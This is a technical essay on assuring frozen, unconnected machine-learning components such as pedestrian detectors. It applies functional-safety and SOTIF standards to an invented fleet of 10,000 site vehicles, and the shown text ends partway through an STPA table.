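# Assuring machine learning components that cannot be monitored or patched after deployment

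## What it means for a learned component to be unmonitored and unpatched

Machine learning software derives its behaviour from examples, whereas conventional software follows rules that somebody wrote. Engineers use it for tasks that are hard to write rules for, especially recognising objects in images, and manufacturers have begun to build it into machines that can injure people. Much of the safety guidance for such machines assumes that the manufacturer monitors the product after sale and corrects any problems. Some products make this impossible because they run offline for their whole service life, send no data back to the manufacturer and never receive software updates. A machine learning component in such a product is an *unconnected component*, and the evidence that it is safe has to exist before release.

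### Training, freezing and learning in service

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) distinguishes a machine learning model from the component that contains it. The model is a function that maps inputs to outputs. The component is that model running on real hardware, plus the code that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs. In the paper's example, a warning system for taxiing aircraft, a neural network searches each camera image for a No Entry sign. Ordinary code then confirms a sign only if the network detects one in enough of 12 consecutive images, so the model can miss the sign in one image without the component failing.

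Training sets the model's parameters, which in an image network can number in the millions. In supervised learning, engineers collect inputs paired with the right answers, such as photographs with boxes drawn around the people in them. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters to bring the model's answers as close as possible to the right ones. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that data determine the model's behaviour, unlike that of conventional software, which follows written instructions. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the training examples are the specification, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

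Delseny and colleagues, a working group drawn largely from aviation, rail and car companies, also separate offline from online learning. In offline learning, the training set is fixed and training ends before the system goes into service. In online learning, the system keeps adjusting its parameters using data it gathers in operation. The group confined its study to offline learning as a reasonable first step towards certification. A *frozen model* is a trained model whose parameters no longer change once it is on the market. "Offline" refers to when training happens, not to whether the product has a network connection, so a phone that downloads a new model every month may still run one that its maker trained offline.

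Freezing a model avoids the risks of updating it, since the network in service remains the one that the maker tested. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes how even benign updates can damage a model, most notably through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys an ability that the model had before. Without guarantees in advance, each update of a safety-critical model requires a complete re-evaluation. The surrounding code has to stay fixed too. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) warns that small changes in preprocessing or in a decision threshold can significantly alter behaviour in the field.

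None of this makes a frozen model's failure rate constant. Such a model is deterministic: the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong. Pai accordingly defines its probability of failure by adding up how often the inputs that it gets wrong occur:

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · Pr(x)

Here w(x) is 1 if the model's output for input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is the frequency of x in use. Freezing the model keeps w constant, but Pr can still change because it depends on the world outside the model.

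Suppose a frozen detector misses 1 in 1,000 people who stand upright and 1 in 20 who crouch, and that 1% of the people it meets are crouching. It then misses 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00149 of them, or about 1.5 in 1,000. If the work changes from stacking pallets to laying pipes, and 10% of the people are now crouching, it misses 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059 of them, or about 6 in 1,000. The miss rate is about four times higher, although the detector's parameters are unchanged.

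*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the training data and the data a system encounters after deployment. The National Academies trace it to gaps in the training data, training on simulations that differ from reality, and rare cases becoming common, as with the crouching workers. Statistical learning achieves a low average error partly by doing worse on rare inputs, which is why a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital can perform worse at one that treats military veterans.

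The sensor can change as well as the scene. Sensors age, and replacing one can be enough to break a model. In *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection*, Du, Doan and colleagues (2023) show that a cloud detector trained on Sentinel-2 satellite images fails on equivalent Landsat 9 images with similar cloud cover. They add that two builds of the same sensor model can differ appreciably, which is a problem for anyone who installs one frozen network behind thousands of cameras.

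The frozen model would have given each of these wrong answers on the day of release if it had received the same input. A maker with unlimited time and imagination could have found them all in the laboratory, but real test sets contain only the inputs that somebody thought of or happened to record.

### Seeing, changing and withdrawing

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the life of a learned component into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Deployment covers integrating the model with the rest of the system, monitoring it and updating it. Data from operation can also be fed back into data management. An unconnected component is still integrated, but it cannot be monitored or updated, and its operational data does not return to data management.

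That loss covers three abilities that often come separately: seeing what happens in the field, changing the model, and withdrawing the product. Makers usually see what happens in the field through *telemetry*, which is data about a product's operation that the product sends back. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes monitoring, adaptation and "assurance renewal", which means deciding whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim. Withdrawal should be considered alongside these because it is the only remedy left to a maker who knows of a defect and cannot repair it.

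A satellite can be much easier to monitor than to patch, because satellite links often give most of their bandwidth to the downlink. PhiSat-1, a small Earth observation satellite, carries a network called CloudScout that discards cloudy images to save transmission capacity. Du and colleagues report that the mission capped the network at 5 MB so that operators could still replace it from the ground. ResNet50, a common image network, occupies 94 MB. At an assumed uplink of 10 kilobits per second, uploading a 5 MB network would take a little over an hour of contact time, and uploading ResNet50 would take about 21 hours. However, a smaller network has less capacity to learn and may be less accurate. Du and colleagues propose updating only a small selection of a network's weights, as little as 1% of them in ResNet50.

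More recent work has made orbital updates more practical, but uplink bandwidth still limits them. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) reports a live software update on BUPT-2, an operational satellite, using a system that can quickly restore the old version after a failure. It also notes that uplinks measured in kilobits cannot carry gigabyte-sized models, even if operators send only the changes from the previous version. Because the satellite cannot be retrieved, operators can withdraw a model only by sending a command to stop using it, which also requires an uplink.

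In a nuclear plant, the separation can be deliberate. A data diode passes data in one direction only. Owl Cyber Defense (2019), which sells them, describes an installation that makes a plant's monitoring data available to office users while removing all inbound access to the plant's operational networks. An advisory committee to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has recommended one-way links, not implemented in software, between systems of high and lower safety significance. The maker of a learned component behind an outward-facing diode could monitor it continuously but could not change it remotely. Someone would have to bring a new version into the plant, though on-site staff could switch the old one off at any time. A fully air-gapped plant has no link at all, so the maker could not monitor the component remotely either. For now, this example is largely about network architecture, because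 the International Atomic Energy Agency describes most proposed AI applications at nuclear plants as still in pilot phases.

The main difficulty with implants is withdrawing them, because that requires surgery. The manufacturer Cochlear describes traditional cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, as "hardwired". Their capabilities stay fixed after surgery, and improvements can come only through the external sound processor. The company's newer Nexa implant, which clinicians fitted more than 550 times in a controlled release at 14 sites, can receive new firmware without another operation. According to One Giant Leap's *Hearing tech can update like a smartphone*, a learned classifier in the external processor sorts incoming sound into five scenes, such as music or speech in noise. That is a prudent place for the classifier because a patient can exchange the processor easily.

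Arcure's *Blaxtair 3 User Manual* (2019) describes a product closer to the unconnected extreme, a camera device that warns drivers of industrial vehicles about pedestrians. Arcure does not state there whether it trained the classifier or programmed it by hand, but the logistics would be the same either way. Recordings and software updates are both transferred through a USB port. To send footage to Arcure, a user plugs in a storage device supplied by the company, waits between a few minutes and a couple of hours, and returns the device. Updates arrive on a similar device and rarely take more than ten minutes. At ten minutes each, updating 10,000 vehicles would take about 1,700 hours, excluding travel to the sites.

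Even with a steady supply of footage obtained this way, Arcure would also learn little about missed detections. The recorder is an optional extra that holds about two hours of footage, roughly a week of normal use, before it overwrites the oldest. By default it records only while an alarm is active and for five seconds afterwards. A person whom the device misses entirely sets off no alarm and so leaves no footage, though a safety engineer would most want to study these cases. PhiSat-1 has the same gap, since a clear image that the network misclassifies as cloudy never reaches the ground.

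The current Blaxtair product offers remote software updates and, through a connected service, remote monitoring. Detectors of the same kind can therefore differ a lot in how connected they are, possibly depending on what the customer buys.

The abilities also depend on one another. A maker who could recall a product but cannot see it in use will seldom know of a reason to recall it, and will usually learn of one from an accident. Conversely, a developer who publishes a model's weights may hear about every failure and still be unable to recall the downloaded copies.

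### Ten thousand site vehicles

In this invented example, a manufacturer sells 10,000 vehicles for building sites and yards. A camera network on each vehicle detects people and stops the vehicle when somebody is in its path. (Arcure forbids customers to connect its device to machine controls in this way, so the invented product has the harder job.) Each vehicle runs for 2,000 hours a year over 10 years and has no data connection. The model is frozen, and the manufacturer will neither monitor nor update it.

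A *hazard* is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. Aviation engineers use the term "failure condition", which Pai treats as a synonym. The main hazard here is a vehicle that keeps moving towards a person in its path. A malfunction such as a broken camera cable could cause this, and so could a network that works exactly as its engineers built it but fails to recognise a man bending over a pipe.

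*Risk* combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. Civil aviation therefore sets lower probability limits for more severe failures. Pai gives the limit for a minor failure condition, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, as 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, with lower limits for anything worse. For the site vehicles, the harm is death or serious injury, so even a small failure rate matters, and it matters more because the fleet is large.

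The fleet's total exposure is 10,000 × 2,000 × 10 = 2 × 10⁸ hours. A dangerous failure here means that the vehicle should stop for a person and does not. At one such failure per million hours, the expected number over the fleet's life is 200, or 20 a year. Some will injure no one, because the person jumps clear or the driver brakes.

At the same rate, a single site would rarely see a dangerous failure. One vehicle runs for 20,000 hours in its life, so its expected number of such failures is 0.02, and if failures are independent, about 98% of vehicles will never have one. An owner of ten vehicles would expect 0.2 failures in a decade. Hardly any customer would see enough failures to suspect a pattern, and the only party that could compare failures across the whole fleet receives no data from it.

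Assuming that failures are independent is optimistic. All 10,000 vehicles run the same frozen model, so an input that causes one to fail will tend to cause the others to fail, and a new style of protective clothing could produce a cluster of failures within a season. The average failure rate can also change. If the fourfold rise from the crouching example began after five years, and dangerous failures rose in proportion, the expected total would be 100 in the first half of the fleet's life and 400 in the second.

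An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system should operate safely. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard. Arcure's manual has an equivalent list of nominal conditions, including light between 100 and 80,000 lux and, for full performance, people at least 150 cm tall. The invented manufacturer might specify level ground, low speed, and daylight or floodlighting. Such limits help but are not enough. The pipe-layers in the earlier calculation stayed within the domain but changed how often one posture occurred in it. Pai therefore counts a careful account of input frequencies as part of defining the domain. The National Academies also warn that many systems will meet wholly novel objects even inside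 their domain.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its top claim might be that the detector keeps the risk to people on site below a stated level. Narrower claims support it (the network misses few enough people, the brakes respond in time), each with test results and a reason why those results support the claim. One reason might be that the test images resemble the sites where the vehicles will work. The manufacturer can make that plausible at release, but for the next ten years it will receive no evidence from the vehicles that it was true.

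Current guidance relies heavily on such evidence. Scholz and colleagues note that both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, emphasise monitoring after deployment. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) call continuous monitoring essential in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). *CUBICS* (2026) builds statistical evidence for safety from components running in the field in "shadow mode", where their outputs have no safety-relevant effect on the system. The National Academies say that systems in open environments require an outer loop of detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining. They add that some assumptions behind a learned component's validity cannot be checked before deployment. The manufacturer of the 10,000 vehicles has no such loop, so it needs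 to work out which parts of its safety argument depend on field feedback and what can replace that feedback.

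## Functional safety and the idea of a fault

Engineers certified safety-critical electronics long before they contained neural networks, mainly through the discipline of *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, covers all industries, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Most of the evidence these standards require exists before the first sale, so they are an obvious starting point for the manufacturer of the 10,000 site vehicles. However, both standards address faults, and a frozen network can fail to detect a person even when it has no fault.

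### From a hazard to an integrity level

IEC 61508 centres on the *safety function*, which puts or keeps a machine in a safe state when a specific hazardous event threatens. The site vehicle's safety function is to stop when a person is in its path. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each and decide how dependable each safety function must be, which the standard expresses as a *safety integrity level* (SIL). For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. The last column below applies these bands to the fleet's 2 × 10⁸ hours.

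| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected number over the fleet's life |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 200 to 2,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 20 to 200 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2 to 20 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 to 2 |

One failure per million hours, the rate assumed earlier for the site vehicles, is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. IEC 61508 has a separate scale, in failures per demand, for functions that a machine needs no more than once a year.

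ISO 26262 uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, with D the most demanding. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers assign a level by rating the severity of the harm (up to S3), the exposure to the situation (up to E4) and how hard the situation is for people to control (up to C3). If none of the ratings is zero, adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives QM ("quality management"), which requires no special safety measures under ISO 26262.

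Site machinery has its own standards, but the invented vehicle can still illustrate the method. A collision could kill someone (S3), people are often in the way (E4), and at low speed the driver or the pedestrian can usually avoid a fatal collision (C2). The total is 9, or ASIL C. If the analysts had expected people to cross the vehicle's path only rarely, they might have chosen E2, for a total of 7, or ASIL A. An unconnected product keeps the level it had at release. If a customer moves the vehicles from a quiet depot to a crowded yard, the exposure rating becomes wrong and the manufacturer does not find out.

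### Random failures and systematic faults

A *fault* is an abnormal condition in a component. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) defines a *failure* as the loss of a required function, or operation in any way other than as required. Random hardware failures occur at unpredictable times, such as when a part wears out or radiation disturbs a memory cell. Engineers know roughly how often parts fail this way, so they can calculate a failure rate for the whole system and compare it with the SIL bands.

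Software does not wear out. Its failures are *systematic*, meaning that each follows deterministically from a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. A programming error, for example, is present in every vehicle from the first day. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, takes the term from IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) later adopted the report unchanged. According to TR 5469, functional safety originally concentrated on random hardware failures and shifted towards systematic ones as software took over safety functions.

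The failure rate of an undiscovered bug is unknown, so the standards address bugs through the software development process. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call this the "safety assurance principle", meaning that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. By their count, ISO 26262 lists 83 software methods, from coding guidelines to integration tests, and recommends each more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. A safety function can therefore satisfy a standard without a measured software failure rate, even though its hardware failure rate is calculated.

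A vehicle can detect many random failures by testing itself, and can then stop without contacting anyone. But a systematic failure, by definition, persists until somebody changes something, and the manufacturer has given up the ability to change an unconnected component.

Both standards also assume that the intended function is safe, so that a system which meets its specification will not cause unreasonable harm. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show how an analysis that relies on this assumption can miss a hazard. In their example, a feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but the perception software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the feature there. The hazard analysis rated this S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, which corresponds to QM, and the analysts considered the driver responsible for checking the road. ISO 21448, which covers systems that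 work as built but are not good enough for the situation, gives less weight to rarity at this stage. It requires a further assessment of the residual risk because both severity and controllability are above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues then assume, rather than measure, that this risk is too high. Their example shows that a QM label does not rule out danger, but it does not show how often the danger occurs.

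### What carries over to a frozen model

Part of any learned component is ordinary software. According to TR 5469, engineers can apply IEC 61508 to the code that executes a model and the tools that translate the model for its chip, much as they would to any other program. Several of the standard's techniques also protect the model's parameters.

Memory errors are the clearest case. A weight of 0.5 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number becomes 0.50000006 if its least significant bit flips, which makes practically no difference. If its highest exponent bit flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ and can swamp every calculation that follows. TR 5469 reports that deep networks have a low vulnerability to such errors overall, and suggests deliberately corrupting individual weights to find out which parts of a network are vulnerable. Freezing the model makes protection easier because the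 correct weights never change, as they would if the model kept learning. The vehicle can therefore compare a checksum of the weights with its value at release every time it starts, and can restore a damaged weight from a second copy.

Faults can also enter between training and release. Developers typically train a network in a framework such as TensorFlow, then one compiler converts it for the target chip and another produces machine code. TR 5469 says that certified tools are difficult to obtain because developers mostly use off-the-shelf software, although a certified tool exists for the conversion step. The manufacturer can check for translation faults by running the same images through the trained model and the compiled version on the vehicle's chip, then investigating any differences. This comparison cannot reveal gaps in the training data, because both versions would make the same errors.

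*Quantisation* stores a network's parameters with fewer bits so that the network fits on a small chip. If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to 256 evenly spaced values, neighbouring values are 2/255, or about 0.0078, apart, and rounding moves a weight by up to 0.0039. Over many weights these changes may cancel out, or they may push a borderline detection below the threshold. A small loss of average accuracy can hide a larger loss on rare postures, so the safety tests should use the quantised model that the customer will receive.

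Configuration control means recording which version of everything went into a product, and it has to cover the data as well as the code. TR 5469 recommends recording where the data came from, who had access to them and their quality. If one of the site vehicles injures somebody in its ninth year, the manufacturer should still be able to establish which weights it was running and which images they were trained on.

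The manufacturer can do all of this before release or build it into the vehicle, so a missing data connection costs it little here.

### A correct program that misses a person

Even if all these checks succeed, and the weights are intact, the compiled network matches the trained one and the surrounding code has no bugs, the vehicle may still drive into a man bending over a pipe. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that a learned component's outputs can be wrong even when its developers have followed a reliable process throughout.

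In their 2018 assessment of ISO 26262's software requirements, Salay and Czarnecki identified two obstacles to applying the standard to machine learning. No one can completely specify what a pedestrian is, since people learn such categories partly from examples. Engineers also cannot read a neural network like code, which rules out manual inspections and walkthroughs. Salay and Czarnecki then calculated what share of the recommended methods would still apply under each obstacle alone, counting a "highly recommended" method twice. When only the specification was missing, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods still applied. When only the model was unreadable, the figures were 26% and 97%.

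A neural person detector faces both obstacles, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can apply to it. These scores weight each method by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends it, not by how many faults it finds, so they measure how well the standard fits the technology rather than how dangerous a network is. Salay and Czarnecki concluded that the standard's approach could work for machine learning only if developers overcame both obstacles, and they proposed partial specifications and new requirements for data sets.

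Some conventional software testing methods can still be applied to neural networks but reveal little about them. Code coverage, for example, measures how much of a program the tests have executed. A typical image network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so testing it with a single photograph can execute nearly all of its code but reveal almost nothing about how it handles crouching people. Safeguards against different risks are also hard to separate. In conventional software, engineers can usually add a protection against one risk and test it separately. TR 5469 warns that adding pictures of crouching workers to a training set can also alter how the network handles other risks.

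Whether a missed person counts as a fault depends partly on how a fault is defined. The miss looks like a systematic failure, since it is deterministic, affects every vehicle and would disappear only with a new design. However, a failure is a departure from a requirement, and "detect all pedestrians" leaves much unspecified, such as whether a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian, an example given in TR 5469. ISO 21448 avoids the question by treating such misses as performance limitations, one form of functional insufficiency. Morikawa and Matsubara propose treating them like component failures instead, so that engineers can apply failure rates to them.

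Their proposal at least gives the manufacturer a number to aim for. It borrows a formula from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people:

largest acceptable probability of a miss = L / D

Here L is the permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of times per hour the machine needs the function. Suppose a person enters a site vehicle's path once every ten hours and the manufacturer wants to meet the SIL 2 upper limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The detector may then miss at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ of these people, or 1 in 100,000. The frozen detector described earlier missed about 1.5 in 1,000, which is about 150 times the permitted rate.

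Morikawa and Matsubara also suggest running three or more differently designed networks side by side, because ISO 26262 treats a combination of three independent hardware faults as safe. If three detectors each independently missed 0.149% of people, the probability that all three would miss the same person would be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹. But crouching people are likely to be difficult for all of them. If each detector misses 1 in 20 crouching people, all three miss 0.05³, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, of them. With 1% of people crouching, the combined miss rate is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 400 times the first estimate. Even this assumes that the detectors fail independently on any given crouching person. Morikawa and Matsubara require independence, but separate designs and training teams do not guarantee it, because all three networks may have trouble with the same posture.

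### Classes of technology, levels of use

When Morikawa and Matsubara wrote in 2020, the functional safety standards still did not recommend AI for safety functions. TR 5469, published in January 2024, notes that some standards forbid it. The report instead sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology is transparent enough for engineers to develop and review it under existing standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction. No adequate methods are known for Class III. One product can contain several classes. For example, the libraries that execute a network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

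TR 5469 combines these classes with levels of use:

- **A1 and A2:** the AI is part of the safety-relevant system. At A1 it can make decisions automatically, as when a network stops the vehicle. At A2 it cannot, as when it only helps with diagnosis.
- **B1 and B2:** developers use the AI only while building the system, with the same distinction about automatic decisions.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act.
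- **D:** the AI is sufficiently isolated to have no effect on the safety function.

The site vehicle's network belongs at A1 and, at best, in Class II. TR 5469 allows this combination but gives no fixed list of requirements for it, so the developer must choose appropriate requirements and justify them. TR 5469 also assumes that at every level except D, all learning takes place offline during development, and a frozen model meets this assumption.

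Its advice for the period after release is less helpful here, because it includes using incident statistics as evidence and retraining models as conditions change. Where retraining is not feasible, it suggests a model that estimates correction factors from its own inputs. This might compensate for a camera whose images have become darker, but it would not train the network to handle a new posture.

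TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will set requirements in Part 1, give guidance in Part 2 and provide examples in Part 3. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI, the British standards body. The German standards body DIN lists February 2025 as the start of the Part 1 project. The series was still incomplete in spring 2026, when the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's project record.

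The next edition of IEC 61508 will depend on the series. The draft, according to a BSI copy, extends the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440. The IEC reports that the hardware part reached the final draft stage in May 2026. Omnex, a consultancy, expects the third edition of ISO 26262 to be published in the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026). A site vehicle sold in late 2026 will work until 2036, and its manufacturer will have no way to update the network to meet the new editions.

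Road vehicles already have a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which was published in December 2024 and concentrates on machine learning. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that it complements rather than replaces ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. If the site vehicles were road vehicles, ISO 26262 would cover a broken camera cable, and ISO 21448 would cover the danger from failing to detect a crouching person. ISO/PAS 8800 would help the manufacturer turn that danger into requirements for the network and its data, such as how many crouching people the training set should contain and in what lighting. It also covers assurance arguments and monitoring after release. A further ISO project, begun in June 2026, will apply it to automotive use cases.

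### Credit for past service

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also offer a route that depends less on examining the model. A *proven in use* argument accepts a component because it has already worked safely for a long time. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the software and processor must be exactly the same as in the earlier service, the model must not be retrained, and the record of use must be long, such as a year or more under IEC 61508. The standards also set numerical criteria, including failure rates and numbers of operations. Morikawa and Matsubara call the proven in use argument the cheapest and easiest of the five approaches they compare, but say its conditions are strict.

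A frozen model automatically meets the condition of sameness, which is difficult for developers who keep improving their models. The 10,000 site vehicles would accumulate 20 million hours in their first year, but none of those hours would count because nobody records what happened in them. An absence of complaints is a poor substitute for records, because the 20 or so dangerous failures expected in that year would be scattered over thousands of sites. The manufacturer also would not know how many hours the vehicles had run or how often people had crossed their paths.

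The manufacturer could try to earn the credit through a trial before general sale. If it recorded 500 vehicles with the same software and chip at customers' sites for a year, the trial would provide a million hours of service. The trial would also need an independent way to spot missed people, such as a second sensor or human reviewers, because a network's own log does not show whom it failed to detect. If the trial uncovered a dangerous pattern, the manufacturer would want to retrain the network, and the record would have to start again from zero.

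Other parts can more easily gain credit for being proven in use. A chip or a brake controller may have years of documented service in connected products, and its failures depend far less on what is in front of the camera. The IEC is revising the proven-in-use annex for the third edition of IEC 61508, with new wording, explanations and examples.

A manufacturer with no field records for a product therefore cannot claim this credit from the product's own service. It can claim credit only from an identical component that somebody has observed in service, and only if that component did similar work. A million safe hours around people stacking pallets would be little evidence that the component is safe around people laying pipes.

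## Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 addresses dangers that functional safety does not cover. It defines the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). The standard applies only to road vehicles, but the manufacturer of the site vehicles can borrow its concepts.

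### Definitions

A *functional insufficiency* can lie in the specification or in the performance. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because the specification omits it. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limitation with the same effect, such as a sensor's short range or a slow processor. The site vehicle has an insufficiency of specification if its specification omits crouching people, and a performance insufficiency if the specification includes them but the network still misses 1 in 20.

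In a learned component, a specification gap can be hard to tell apart from a performance limit, because the training examples act as part of the specification. For example, a training set with ten crouching people among 100,000 could count as either. The distinction still matters because a specification gap calls for a new requirement, while a performance limit may call for more data, another sensor or a narrower use.

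A *triggering condition* is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It may consist of several circumstances that build up gradually. An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. Rain may be a triggering condition for some systems but not others. ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until analysts have established that it can set off such a reaction.

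What ISO calls direct misuse can also be a triggering condition. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway function in a town, where the vehicle then ignores a stop sign. Running the site vehicles in an unlit tunnel would also be direct misuse by their owner. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the system commits indirect misuse. Falling asleep does not cause the system's error, but it leaves the driver unable to correct it. A driver who stops looking ahead because the vehicle brakes by itself would also be committing indirect misuse.

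### From a road sign to a collision

ISO illustrates the triggering condition with automatic emergency braking. On a motorway, the system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. ISO's example ends with the braking, but its model of cause and effect continues to the harm:

1. Some circumstance, perhaps a large sign straight ahead on a bend, makes the sign resemble a vehicle. This is the triggering condition.
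2. It activates a performance insufficiency, the perception software's tendency to misclassify such signs.
3. The software reports a vehicle that is not there. ISO calls a wrong output from one element an *output insufficiency*.
4. The car brakes hard for no reason, which is the hazardous behaviour.
5. Another car is close behind. The hazard and this circumstance together make a *hazardous event*.
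6. The driver behind cannot brake or swerve in time, and the collision injures someone.

If the car brakes at 0.5 g for two seconds from 108 km/h, it slows to about 73 km/h. A car following 20 m behind would hit it about three seconds after the braking began if the driver did nothing. An attentive driver would probably avoid the collision, so the same misread sign may or may not cause harm.

The chain also shows where a designer can intervene. If the car brakes only when a radar confirms the camera's report, a misread sign alone does not make it brake. The camera has a *multiple-point* functional insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with an insufficiency elsewhere. The site vehicle relies on one camera network, so the network's insufficiencies are *single-point* and lead directly to hazardous behaviour.

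### Ways of finding triggering conditions

*Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) reports that no mature method exists for systematically identifying triggering conditions. Engineers instead combine several partial methods.

The simplest method is a factor table, which lists everything about a scenario that might matter. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presents one for a mobile robot that brakes when its four lidars, which measure distance with laser light, detect an obstacle. The list is a tree in which environmental conditions branch into weather and illumination, weather branches into rain, snow and fog, and each of these has light, medium and heavy forms. The team then asked how each condition would affect the robot's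 sensing, decisions and brakes.

Heavy rain shows why they asked about all three. The robot starts to brake at a distance that allows for its speed v, response time ρ, possible acceleration a during that time, and braking deceleration b:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

At 50 km/h, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², this gives about 40 m. If a wet surface reduced b to 3 m/s² (an assumed figure), the robot would need 57 m and would hit the obstacle even though its lidars had detected the obstacle perfectly. In their first pass, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues added only one condition at a time, which makes causes easier to identify but leaves out combinations.

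Factor tables can draw on accident records. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists 210 scenario variables, many from a database of fatal crashes. Becker and colleagues applied these variables and other methods to a generic motorway system and identified 59 potential triggering events from technical limits and 22 from misuse. In one, the lane markings disappear and the system follows the vehicle ahead, whose driver is swerving. They did no simulation or testing, so the events are plausible but not demonstrated.

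Analysts can make brainstorming more systematic by applying guide words such as "not provided", "less", "more" and "too early" to an intended action. In *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues did this for an automated people mover approaching a bus stop, where it should keep its lane and stop. Applying "provided incorrectly" led them to a scenario in which the vehicle leaves its lane and mounts the pavement where passengers are waiting. Applying "not provided" to the fact that the bus stop is valid led to one in which the vehicle stops in the wrong place and surprises the traffic behind.

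Analysts use guide words to identify the hazardous behaviour and *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) to help find its causes. In STPA, they first state the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the system as controllers exchanging commands and feedback, list the commands that would be unsafe in some context, and work out how each could come about. Ahlbrecht and colleagues require each explanation to include at least one triggering condition and one functional insufficiency. In their example, snow covers a kerb, and a vehicle that was not designed to handle covered kerbs drives over it towards a waiting passenger.

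An *ontology* defines concepts and the relations between them in a form that a computer can process. Wan's ontology covers scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres, and a tool uses it to generate triggering conditions automatically. This should reduce omissions and duplicated work, but the tool can combine only concepts that somebody has entered.

Simulation lets engineers try many variations cheaply. Becker and colleagues interviewed experts who said that when a road test reveals a new kind of scenario, variations of it can guide simulation testing. Engineers can also let a search algorithm adjust the scene until the simulated vehicle comes too close to someone. However, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues point out that realistic sensor models are very complex to develop. A failure in a rendered image may not occur with a real camera, so the manufacturer would need to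 reproduce it with the actual hardware.

### STPA for the site vehicle

For the site vehicles, the loss is an injury, and the hazard is a vehicle moving towards a person in its path. The controllers are the driver and the on-board computer, which receives the network's detections and commands the brakes. Applying guide words to the braking command produces four unsafe versions of it. The vehicle and the causes in the table are invented.

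| Braking command | Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A man crouches behind a stack of pipes with only his back visible | Performance: the network misses many people who are crouching and partly hidden |
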